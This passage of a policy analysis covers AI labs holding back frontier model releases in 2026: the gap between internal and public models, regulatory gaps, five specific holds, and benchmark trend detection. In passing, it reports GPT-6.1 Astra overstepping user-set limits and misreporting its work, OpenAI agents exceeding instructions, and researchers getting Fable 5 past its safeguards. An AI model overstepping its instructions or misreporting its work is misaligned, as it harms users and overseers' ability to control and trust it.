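Anthropic's finances could make it easier to hold back a model or add pressure to release one. The company raised $81 billion when it listed on the stock market in November 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the Associated Press reported. The $81 billion is more than a year of sales at the rate SemiAnalysis estimated for August, so Anthropic could afford to hold back a model for some time. But the valuation is about 23 times that annual rate, and investors will expect revenue to keep growing quickly. Employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

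Labs may be able to earn money from a model without letting outsiders use it freely. Mills reports that some people favour keeping the strongest models inside the companies and giving outsiders access through products for business, science and mathematics. A drug company, for example, could buy the model's help with a particular problem but not use it for anything else. Other labs would then find it much harder to distil the model or use it as a research tool.

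### Is the gap growing?

The gap between internal and public models can mean two things. One is a gap in months, the time for which a lab has had a model better than anything it sells. The other is a gap in capability, the difference between the two models' scores. They are related by the pace of progress:

gap in points = points gained per year × gap in months / 12

There is little sign that the gap in months has grown. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 seven months before releasing it in 2023. The three unreleased Anthropic models that METR learned about finished training between July and October 2026, so the oldest was at most four months old at the end of October. Data from two labs at different times isn't enough to establish a trend, and either company may have had other models that outsiders never heard of. The gap also shrinks whenever a lab releases a model, as OpenAI did a week before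 the Axios report.

The gap in capability could have grown even if the gap in time shrank. At the frontier's recent pace of about 15 ECI points a year, a seven-month gap amounts to nearly 9 points. If progress inside a lab is 1.9 times as fast, a four-month gap amounts to 9.5 points, or between 7.5 and 14 across METR's interval for the speed-up. This calculation assumes that a speed-up measured at one company applies to the whole frontier, and that an unreleased model is ahead in every area, though it might be exceptional only at mathematics. But if labs are getting faster, each month of withholding leaves the public further behind than it used to, and the insiders' claims in the Axios report are consistent with that.

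### What outsiders cannot see

When a company sells a model, its customers, rivals and independent researchers all test it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points out that internal use doesn't bring this outside testing, so regulators can't independently find out which models exist, what they can do or what the company uses them for. Developers can also change internal models continuously, without the version numbers and launch dates that help outsiders keep track of products.

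Laws written for products handle this badly. The same paper compared four sets of rules as they stood in January 2026:

| Rules | Treatment of internal models | Main omission |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Probably covered once a company puts them to its own use | Detailed report due only when a model goes on the market |
| California's SB 53 | Covered; quarterly summaries of the risks of internal use | Summaries are confidential and nobody verifies them independently |
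| New York's RAISE Act (in force from January 2027) | Covered in a similar way; developers must register | Registration identifies the company but not its internal models |
| A proposed US federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | No enforcement until outside release | A model that stays internal can escape notice entirely |

The European code requires a developer to describe how it has used a model internally, including to develop other models. But this description is part of the report that accompanies a market release, so regulators may learn of a hold only after it has ended, and a cancelled model might never get a report. In California and New York, a company's duties depend partly on whether it uses a model "extensively", a term neither law defines.

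Charnock and colleagues add that neither SB 53 nor the European code specifies what developers should disclose about internal models, so they propose a list. Developers would report how their internal models relate to their public ones, what share of internal computing goes to each, how long the models work without human direction, and how the models score on a few tests of research skill. They would update the scores with each major internal model or every 90 days, whichever came sooner. Comparing these scores with those of public models would give a rough measure of the capability gap, and repeating the comparison would show whether the gap was growing.

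Publishing everything on the list could also speed up the race. Charnock and colleagues warn that if a lab revealed a large shift of computing power towards internal use, its rivals might feel compelled to accelerate their own research. They suggest giving such details to regulators or trusted auditors and publishing only summaries.

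## What happened when releases were held back in 2026?

Five holds on frontier releases became public between April and November 2026. Anthropic chose to restrict Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI chose to hold back two versions of its Astra model. The other two holds came from the US government, which ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of Claude Fable 5 and asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6. Anthropic objected to the Fable 5 order, so it was not release restraint in the strict sense, but customers still lost access.

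| Model | Who decided | Length of hold | Training and internal use | Nearest rival | What the public could use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 63 days (7 April to 9 June) | Both continued | GPT-5.5, after 16 days | Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8; GPT-5.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | US government, by order | 18 days (12 to 30 June) | Order barred foreign staff from the model; no halt to training reported | GPT-5.5, already on sale | Claude Opus 4.8; GPT-5.5 |
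| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the White House's request | About two weeks, to 9 July | No halt reported | Fable 5, finished earlier | GPT-5.5; Fable 5 from 1 July |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 27 days (7 August to 3 September) | OpenAI slowed both | Date of a match unclear; Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 around the same time | GPT-5.6; Fable 5 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | 50 days (28 September to 17 November), until a successor came out | Training of top models paused a week earlier | Level unknown; Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon came out in the seventh week | GPT-6 Astra; Claude Opus 5.5 |

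All five holds were shorter than 90 days, the median time another lab has needed to match a new record on the ECI. But in the best-documented case, a rival needed only 16 days.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. Because early signs of the model's ability worried the company, it had first spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage internal systems, which it had not done with earlier models, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). On 7 April Anthropic announced the model and said it would not make it generally available.

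Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. The company wanted people who maintain important software to use the model before attackers could. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's written rules for handling dangerous models, did not require the restriction. Willison (2026) supported the decision in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

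Anthropic gave access to the model through a programme for defending software. *Claude Project Glasswing* names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations. Google was also a launch partner, so one of Anthropic's main rivals could use the model while the public could not. The terms restricted partners to security work, which should have prevented Google from using the model to build its own, but outsiders cannot check whether it did.

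Cost may have been another reason to limit access, though Anthropic did not say so. It charged partners $125 per million output tokens, five times its price for Opus 4.8. A model that expensive would have attracted fewer ordinary customers, and running it might have strained the company's computing capacity.

Development continued while releases were held back. In April Anthropic wrote that it was working on the next generation of models for general access, along with the safeguards they would need. There is also outside evidence that Mythos Preview itself improved. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute tested one version before the April announcement and later received a newer one, which did better on the institute's security tests. Customers who could see only the name "Mythos Preview" would not have known that the model had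 changed. The institute noted that later versions of the same model can noticeably change its estimate of what frontier models can do.

Anthropic's staff had a Mythos-class model for 15 weeks before the public did. The company reported that the model raised their productivity fourfold, but it attributed the leap in the model's own abilities to causes other than AI speeding up the company's research. It also concluded that the model had not yet doubled the pace of progress, but said it was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

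Anthropic released Fable 5, the first publicly available model of this class, on 9 June. It uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to trusted partners, but has stronger safeguards. When a user asks for something risky in biology or computer security, Fable 5 usually passes the request to the weaker Opus 4.8. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, quotes an Anthropic executive as saying the company released it then because it had become more confident in these safeguards. Nolan also notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock market listing just over a week earlier. The increased confidence and the filing could both have influenced the release date.

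The safeguards affected only a small part of the model's use. In Anthropic's early data, at least 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable 5. So the restriction that remained after 9 June did little to stop rivals from using the model for programming in their own research.

Preparing the release did take up some of Anthropic's effort. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says that in the month before the launch, the company moved staff from various teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards. Some of these people might otherwise have worked on the next model. Anthropic did not say how many people it moved or what they had been doing, so outsiders can't estimate how much this delayed the next model, if at all. A lab that kept a dangerous model entirely to itself would avoid much of the effort of preparing it for release.

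### Did GPT-5.5 match Mythos Preview?

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it expected another company to need six to 18 months to release a model with similar security skills, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after the announcement. Anthropic's forecast looks badly wrong if the two models were equally capable. The AI Security Institute's tests allow a rough comparison.

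The AI Security Institute had built a simulated company network on which a model must complete 32 steps to take full control. A person would need about 20 hours, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten attempts, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

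GPT-5.5 finished the same exercise in two of ten attempts in the institute's first report, on 30 April, and in three of ten in its May update. The May figure equals Mythos Preview's April result. Axios reported that GPT-5.5 also did better than Mythos Preview on a range of shorter security puzzles.

Ten attempts is a small sample, however. Three successes in ten are compatible with any true success rate from about 7% to 65%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A model with a true rate of 15% would finish at least three attempts about 18% of the time, and one with a true rate of 60% would finish three or fewer about 5% of the time. The identical scores show that both models could sometimes complete the whole exercise, which no model had done before April, but they don't show that both could do so equally often.

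A newer version of Mythos Preview then finished six of ten attempts, twice GPT-5.5's score. But if the two models were equally good, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in about 37% of such comparisons. A second simulated network, which no model had completed before, provides better evidence that Anthropic was ahead. The newer version completed it in three of ten attempts, and the institute reported no completion by GPT-5.5.

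The models scored almost the same on the institute's collection of shorter tasks. On its six longest tasks, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours, Mythos Preview succeeded every time. GPT-5.5 did so on five, and on the sixth too once the institute removed its limit on how much text the model could process. When two models both score near 100%, one may still be much stronger on harder tasks that the test does not include.

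Even the network exercise is easier than a real attack. The simulated networks had no defenders and did not penalise a model for setting off alarms, so two models with the same score might perform very differently against a well-protected company. A model's score also depends on how much computing power the tester allows. The institute found that Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. In its May update, the institute warned against treating any single benchmark as a precise measure of capability.

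A security test is also weak evidence of ability in writing, mathematics or AI research, and general capability matters more for the field's pace. GPT-5.5 Pro scored about the same on Epoch AI's index as Fable 5, the first public model of the Mythos class. But *Behold Mythos!* reports that the June models led a different index, by the company Artificial Analysis, and tests of programming and scientific research. GPT-5.5 was therefore probably close to the Mythos models in general ability and slightly behind them in security.

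If so, the restriction barely delayed OpenAI at this level of capability. Sixteen days is too short for a new training run, so OpenAI must have trained GPT-5.5 before it could study Mythos Preview. In the formula for a rival's delay, T − L was close to zero, because OpenAI needed about 16 days from the announcement unaided and would have needed about as long if Anthropic had put the model on sale. The announcement might have persuaded OpenAI to release GPT-5.5 a little sooner, but there is no direct evidence for that.

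OpenAI's GPT-5.5 partly replaced the model Anthropic had restricted. Customers who wanted the best model for programming or office work could buy GPT-5.5 from late April. But people who wanted help with hacking could not simply switch, because OpenAI put strict safeguards on the public version and gave a more permissive one only to vetted defenders. The release of GPT-5.5 therefore ended any wait for a more capable general model, but it did not defeat the security purpose of Anthropic's restriction.

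The restriction could have mattered more for developers that copy from the leaders' outputs. Counting the later suspension, outsiders without special access could use a Mythos-class Claude for only three days between 7 April and 1 July. A lab that could make no progress without its outputs would have lost about 12 weeks. That is an upper limit because labs could still copy from Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July anyway. Anthropic also showed all of these labs what was possible, even while it withheld the model, by publishing benchmark results in a system card of more than 240 pages.

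### The suspension of Fable 5

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government applied export controls to it and to Mythos 5. The order barred all foreign nationals, wherever they lived, from using the models. Anthropic could not check customers' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

An official told Axios that the government had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). The government was alarmed by a report that another company had found a way around the safeguards. The official said the model should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps in a few weeks. Anthropic later identified the other company as Amazon, whose researchers had got Fable 5 to point out several software flaws and show how one of them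 could be exploited.

Anthropic disputed the danger. It found that older models, including some from its competitors, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that applying this standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in saying so. According to Anthropic, US government researchers later agreed that its safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

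The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. A lab that withholds a model by choice normally lets its own staff keep using it, so this hold could have slowed research in a way that a voluntary one would not. Anthropic did not say how many employees lost access or what effect this had. Other Claude models stayed available, and the company reported no halt to training.

On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, including more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). By then Anthropic was working on a new filter that, it said, blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, although the filter also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In a letter seen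 by Reuters and reported by the German broadcaster DW, the US commerce secretary wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively. Anthropic also promised to give the government expanded early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security.

Bove concluded that when the models returned, the labs were in the same competitive position as two weeks earlier. That seems right for the public frontier. During the suspension, customers could use GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8, and no other lab released a model that matched Fable 5's ECI score. The suspension was also too short for a rival to train a new frontier model in response.

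The direct cost to Anthropic was probably small too. At the sales rate SemiAnalysis estimated for August, Anthropic would take in about $3.2 billion in 18 days. Only part of that would have come from Fable 5, and many customers could switch to another Claude model. The suspension may have had a larger effect on later decisions, because Anthropic and its investors now knew that the government could take a new model off the market within days.

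### The delay to GPT-5.6

In late June the White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed to release it in stages, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. Selected users had a limited preview until the public release on 9 July, about two weeks after the request became public. Fable 5 was still suspended when the White House made the request, and national security concerns led to both the suspension and the request.

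GPT-5.6 Sol, the model OpenAI delayed, scored slightly below Anthropic's existing Fable 5 on the ECI. By this measure, the delay did not withhold a new level of capability, though it briefly reduced the choice of models near the top.

For the last few days of June, neither Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6 was open to the general public, and the strongest widely available models were older ones such as GPT-5.5. Together, the two holds left the public with weaker models than either hold would have alone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, giving customers a stronger alternative to GPT-5.6 for the eight days before GPT-5.6's public release.

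Nothing indicates that OpenAI stopped training or using GPT-5.6 during the preview. The strongest argument that the request could slow development was about what might happen if such requests became routine. Aaron Levie, the chief executive of the software company Box, told Axios that labs had been constantly overtaking one another and that this pressure had helped drive progress. The investor Paul Kedrosky thought the intervention was very bad for AI companies' valuations. If valuations fell, labs could raise less money for computers, though Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed in November. Neither man estimated the size of the effect.

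Critics also worried that Chinese labs would catch up while the US government delayed American releases. David Sacks, Donald Trump's former AI adviser, warned that restricting access would undercut the president's strategy for winning a race with China. But a two-week delay is small compared with the four to ten months by which open-weight developers, most of them Chinese, trailed the frontier. The delay also applied only to the release. If OpenAI kept working on its next model, the delay gave Chinese labs at most two weeks in the market and didn't help them catch up with OpenAI's internal models.

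### GPT-6 Astra

In its next hold, OpenAI slowed the model's development as well as delaying its release. On 7 August, the company said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had "critical" security capabilities, the top level in its internal rules for dangerous models. It said it would expand testing before any release and, as those rules require, slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

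A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the government about the delay. The government was working out at the time how to review models before release, and OpenAI may have preferred to act before being asked. Still, this delay was more OpenAI's own decision than the GPT-5.6 delay was.

OpenAI also stopped internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, and it paused some training that month. It moved tests into isolated environments and monitored every use in which the model could act on its own. Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told a security conference that the company had begun "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

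These measures could directly slow capabilities progress inside OpenAI, because researchers who are waiting for a secure environment run fewer experiments and get less help from internal models. OpenAI published no estimate of the time lost. The delay came from how OpenAI handled the model internally, so releasing Astra to customers sooner would not have avoided it.

OpenAI began the rollout on 3 September, 27 days after its announcement, and restricted the strongest security functions. The actual delay could have been longer or shorter, because OpenAI had not announced an earlier release date. Some of the extra testing might have taken place in August anyway.

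No test comparing Astra with its rivals is as useful here as the one that compared Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5. The public could use GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 during the hold. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 around the time of Astra's rollout, so customers did not have to depend on OpenAI for a new model. These releases are not evidence that Anthropic was responding to OpenAI's delay, because both companies had been releasing models every few weeks before August, and Anthropic would have needed to start training Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 well before OpenAI spoke publicly about Astra.

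### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an improved model, because it did not reliably stay within the limits users had set. The model also fell short in how it told users about its work. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the company wanted a model that would not give up at the first obstacle, but that persistence also made it more likely to do things nobody had authorised. GPT-6.1 Astra was less inclined to give up than earlier models.

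This danger differs from the one that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview. A model that oversteps its instructions can cause trouble for honest users and the lab's own staff, so keeping it inside the company does not remove the risk, as it might if the only concern were criminals obtaining the model.

Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* called the decision a delay, while other reports treated the model as cancelled. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days later, on 17 November. This improved Astra was a different version from the one OpenAI had held back.

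OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models in the week before the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, after disclosing that some of its AI agents had exceeded their instructions. The training pause makes the effect of the hold hard to isolate. If OpenAI's research slowed in October, the pause is a more likely cause than the lack of sales from GPT-6.1 Astra.

Anthropic and Google both released new models before OpenAI's replacement arrived. The technology blog TecAdmin (2026), which compiled the dates from the companies' announcements, lists these:

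| Date | Release | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | Strong model that uses fewer tokens than Carbon |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | New top model for general use |
| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic) | The same model with fewer safeguards, for verified organisations |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | Google's most capable reasoning model |
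| 12 November | Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | Fast, cheaper model for everyday use |

Google released another model, Gemini 4 Neon, on 18 November, which missed the cutoff by a day. Carbon had been available to some security defenders since late October, so Google had it slightly earlier than its public release date suggests. In China, Alibaba released Qwen4-Max on 16 November.

The results that Anthropic and OpenAI reported don't show whether OpenAI had a lead to lose, because they don't put the companies' models on a common scale. Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 in September, and Fable 5.2 then beat it on almost every test that Anthropic reported. OpenAI mostly compared GPT-6.2 Astra with its own GPT-6 Astra, and reported a gain of 6.2 points on a test of professional work. The results also don't show a single winner. In Anthropic's results, Gemini 4 Carbon beat Fable 5.2 by 53.9% to 51.4%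 on a test of automating office tasks.

From 9 to 17 November, Anthropic's new flagship was on sale while OpenAI's best public model was still GPT-6 Astra, first offered in September. Google's Carbon was also on general sale for seven of those eight days. The models' ranking is less clear than these dates. If GPT-6.2 Astra was at least as good as both rival models, OpenAI was most exposed to competition for about a week. If it was worse, OpenAI remained behind after the hold, though not necessarily because of it.

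OpenAI and Anthropic appear to have been close competitors by then, judging by their prices. Both charged $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for their flagships, 20% less than for the models these replaced. A company with a clear lead could probably have charged more than its rival. But matching prices are only weak evidence of equal capability, because labs also consider running costs and the need to win customers when they set prices.

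On this evidence, OpenAI more likely lost weeks than a secure lead. If it had released GPT-6.1 Astra at the end of September, it would have been selling an improved model six weeks before Fable 5.2 came out. It may have lost customers and useful feedback in that time, but it was selling a successor about a week after its rivals released their new flagships.

OpenAI may also have been well into developing the successor before it held anything back. GPT-6.2 Astra's knowledge cutoff is 18 May 2026, more than four months before the decision on GPT-6.1. A cutoff date does not show when training started or ended, but OpenAI could have built both versions on the same pre-trained model. If it did, much of the expensive work was already done by September, leaving the later training that shapes how a model behaves. That would explain how OpenAI replaced a shelved model in seven weeks even after pausing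 some of its training.

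## Has the pace of releases or of measured progress changed?

The holds of 2026 did not reduce the supply of new models. The leading companies released models faster in October and November, while OpenAI was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, than earlier in the year. Measured capability also kept rising, possibly faster than before. But the holds were so short, and the measurements are so imprecise, that the data would look much the same whether the holds had delayed the field by a month or two or not at all.

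### Counting releases

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta released 44 models between 1 January and 18 November 2026, according to *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), an article in the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala. Twelve of these came out in the six weeks from 7 October, or about two a week, compared with 0.8 a week before that. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra for nearly all of those six weeks but still released GPT-6.1 Terra, another model in the series, which shows that a lab can keep releasing models while it holds back its best one.

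Amar Ujala counts cheap models as well as flagships. Six of Google's 11 models belong to its Flash and Flash-Lite lines, which are faster and less capable than its top models. OpenAI's 14 include three sizes of GPT-5.6 released on the same day. A company that splits one generation into three sizes triples its count without improving its best model any faster.

On 19 June 2026, Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about AI, argued that if AI could help to improve itself even slightly, labs with this help should release products and models more often. He thought this was happening only at Anthropic and OpenAI. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) tested the claim by counting only flagship models and major new versions since the start of 2023. In the year to June 2026, Anthropic released six such models, about three times its earlier rate, and OpenAI released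 five, more than double its earlier rate. DeepSeek stayed at about two a year.

These numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion. If Anthropic went from two releases in one year to six in a later one, the increase could be chance. With releases coming at random at a constant average rate, at least six of the eight would fall in the later year about 14% of the time. Google's rate also rose, to four a year, after a burst in the spring of 2026. SwiftAlerts recorded no frontier model from Meta since April 2025, although Meta had released Muse Spark in April 2026. SwiftAlerts cautioned that more funding, better management or a decision to ship more often could explain a rising count just as well as self-improvement could.

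The counts depend heavily on the rule for what to include. The table compares these two counts with the number of models from each company in Epoch AI's table of scores, which runs to 13 August 2026.

| Company | Flagships, 2023 to June 2026 (SwiftAlerts) | Scored models, 1 January to 13 August 2025 (Epoch AI) | Scored models, 1 January to 13 August 2026 (Epoch AI) | All models, 1 January to 18 November 2026 (Amar Ujala) |
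|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 13 | 4 | 7 | 12 |
| OpenAI | 11 | 13 | 11 | 14 |
| Google | 8 | 10 | 7 | 11 |
| Meta | 7 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Total | 39 | 29 | 28 | 44 |

Anthropic released 13 models in three and a half years by one counting rule, and 12 in less than eleven months by another. Epoch AI's table is the only one of the three that can be used to compare the same months in different years, and its total hardly changed between 2025 and 2026. Anthropic's count rose and OpenAI's fell, which supports only half of Mollick's claim. This comparison is also rough, because Epoch AI doesn't score every model.

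Counting only the models that set a new record on the ECI is more useful, since small or cheap variants rarely set one. In Epoch AI's table, the median gap between records was about 60 days from September 2024 to October 2025, and about 45 days from then until June 2026. Each record beat the previous one by about two points in both periods. But by 1 September, no model in the table had beaten the record Claude Fable 5 set 12 weeks earlier, on 9 June, so the shorter gaps could have been partly luck.

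### The trend before and after April 2026

Epoch AI has found one clear change in the ECI's slope, and it came two years before the recent holds. The best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year after it, though Epoch AI warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. Epoch AI reports that growth in METR's time horizon also sped up, by 40% in October 2024. The change roughly coincided with the first reasoning models and with the labs' growing use of reinforcement learning. When Epoch AI later split the models by type instead of by date, it found that scores rose by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others.

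Anthropic announced the first hold of 2026, on Mythos Preview, in April, so that is the natural month at which to look for another change. The best score at the start of that month belonged to GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March. Between September 2024 and that release, the record had risen at 14.8 points a year. The rate afterwards depends on where the calculation stops:

| End of period | Best score by then | Rise since 5 March 2026 | Rise per year |
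|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June (Claude Fable 5) | 162.5 | 3.9 | 15 |
| 1 September (no new record) | 162.5 | 3.9 | 8 |
| 9 November (Claude Fable 5.2) | 174 | 15.4 | 23 |

Someone who measured the pace of progress on 1 September could have concluded that holding back releases had halved it, but by mid-November they could have used the same method to conclude that progress had sped up by half.

The November score comes from Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's data. According to Zvi's *AI #195*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released eight days after Fable 5.2, matched it on the ECI. Two labs reached this level at almost the same time, so the jump is probably not a fluke of how one company tuned its model.

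The jump might still be smaller than it looks, because the November score and the earlier ones come from different editions of the index. All the recent records are above 150, the scale's upper fixed point, and new benchmarks can stretch or compress the scale there. Globaia gives GPT-4 a score of 122, while Epoch AI's September table gave the original version 126. The difference could be a revision, or Globaia may be using a later version of GPT-4, which scored 122 in September. If the new edition raised the top scores by 4 points, the rise since March would be 17 points a year instead of 23.

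Individual benchmarks suggest that the improvement is real but uneven. In Anthropic's reported results, listed in Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 beat the company's September model, Opus 5.5, by about 2 percentage points on operating a computer and by more than 25 on simulated robotics. The size of the jump in any combined score therefore depends a good deal on which tests it includes.

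Epoch AI had also published a forecast. If the trend to June 2026 continued, the next record on 9 November should have been about 168, with a 90% chance of falling between 164 and 174. Fable 5.2 scored at the very top of that range. At the old pace, the field would have needed another five months to reach that score. This is some evidence of acceleration, and it is certainly not consistent with a large slowdown.

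METR's data from inside Anthropic also suggest acceleration. On Anthropic's version of the index, the company's released and internal models together improved by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 afterwards, according to Globaia. When METR added other labs' models, the speed-up fell from 1.9 times to 1.4 times. METR offered two explanations. Anthropic may have been behind the frontier in 2025, in which case some of its speed-up was catching up and 1.4 is closer to the true figure for the field. Or other labs may have tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks, in which case 1.4 is too low.

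Infobae reports METR's overall judgement as 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, which is less precise than the benchmark figures alone. The index uses tasks that are easy to check, so it could exaggerate the real improvement. METR dates the acceleration from October 2025, six months before Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, so the holds did not start it. There is also no sign in METR's figures that the holds stopped it.

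### Could the index show a hold?

At 15 points a year, the frontier rises by 1.25 points a month. If a hold delayed the whole field, the line would drop below its old path by:

drop in points = 1.25 × delay in months

To notice the drop, an observer would have to distinguish it from the index's ordinary noise. The table shows the size of several sources of noise in months of progress, using figures from Epoch AI's September table and an earlier edition of the scores.

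| What moves a score | ECI points | Months of progress |
|---|---|---|
| One-month delay to the whole field | 1.25 | 1 |
| A delay as long as the longest hold of 2026 (63 days) | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| Typical distance of a record-setting model from the trend line | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Revision of GPT-5.5 Pro's score between editions | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Revision of Muse Spark's score between editions | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Half the width of the 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
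| Distance from the trend to the bottom of the forecast range, 9 November | 3.5 | 2.8 |

A one-month delay would shift the trend line by about as much as record-setting models normally vary around it. Score revisions between the two editions are larger than that and go in both directions. GPT-5.5 Pro gained 2.4 points, while Muse Spark lost 2.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 2.0.

The last row gives the best estimate of what an observer could detect from one model. Epoch AI's forecast range allows for errors in the scores and for the usual scatter of models around the trend line. A model would have to score 3.5 points below the forecast, or nearly three months of progress, to fall outside the range. All five holds of 2026 were shorter than that.

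Several late models would be easier to detect than one, because their errors partly cancel. If the errors were independent, the average of four records would have half the margin of error of one, so a delay of about six weeks might be detectable. But all four would have to be late by that much, and the errors aren't fully independent, because the models take many of the same tests and the observer compares them all with the same trend line.

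The line also tracks the best model from any lab, so a hold lowers it only if no other lab releases a comparable model. During Anthropic's hold on Mythos Preview, the longest of the year, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which put the public frontier slightly above the trend, by 1.6 points.

A persistent policy of restraint would also be hard to see because it could lower the line without permanently changing its slope. If every lab began holding each new model for an extra two months and otherwise worked as before, the line would fall 2.5 points behind once and then climb at the old rate. The slope would change permanently only if the holds kept getting longer or slowed the research itself.

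Epoch AI would also have trouble detecting a modest change in slope. In December 2025, Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* estimated the rise at 15.5 points a year, with a 90% interval from 13 to 18. If restraint cut the field's pace by a tenth, from 15 points a year to 13.5, the new rate would still be inside that interval. The field would fall behind its old path by only 1.5 points a year, so it would take more than two years to reach the 3.5-point gap that would make a single model stand out. By then, new training methods or more help from AI could easily have changed the trend by more than that.

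The index can therefore rule out a large effect more easily than a small one. If the holds had stopped progress across the field from April to November, the best score in November would have been about 159, far below the forecast range. The actual score of 174 rules that out, even if it is later revised by several points. It doesn't rule out a delay of a month or two, because progress might have been even faster without the holds.

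### Models missing from the line

Claude Mythos Preview does not appear in Epoch AI's September table, although Anthropic had announced it five months earlier. Epoch AI combines at least four benchmark scores for each model, and a withheld model may not have that many. An earlier edition of the table lists an unreleased Google DeepMind system, AI Co-Mathematician, but gives it no Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) score.

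Mythos Preview is not on Epoch AI's trend line, but it scored 159.2 on Anthropic's version of the index, according to Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*. The two scales are not identical, but both use scores from many benchmarks and the values are probably close. When Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, the record was 158.6 and Epoch AI's trend line stood at 159.5. If it had been included, Mythos Preview would have set a new record by less than a point and held it for 16 days, until GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7.

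Leaving out Mythos Preview therefore barely affected the line for the whole field, but it affected Anthropic's own line much more. The company's best released model in early April, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 155.0, so customers looking only at Anthropic's products would have underestimated the company by about four points, which is more than three months of progress at the field's usual pace.

The comparison also changes if it is dated from 24 February, when Anthropic's staff began using the model. The public record was then 156.2, three points below the score Anthropic later reported. Three points is an upper estimate of the gap that day, because the February version may have been weaker than the one Anthropic announced. The gap lasted only until 5 March, when GPT-5.4 Pro came within a point of the reported score.

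Labs could reduce this problem by publishing measurements that don't depend on a release. According to Zvi's *AI #196*, in November 2026 OpenAI published a history of improvements in its pre-training perplexity, a measure of prediction error, and proposed that labs use such figures to monitor their pace. A lab can calculate perplexity for any model it trains, released or not, but the figures would largely miss gains from reinforcement learning.

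### Delayed releases in Europe

Regional delays are another way to look for the effects of restricting access, because a company releases the same model in one place and withholds it in another. For *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, compiled 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It checked whether each model reached the European Union and the United Kingdom at the same time as the United States, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason when a model did not.

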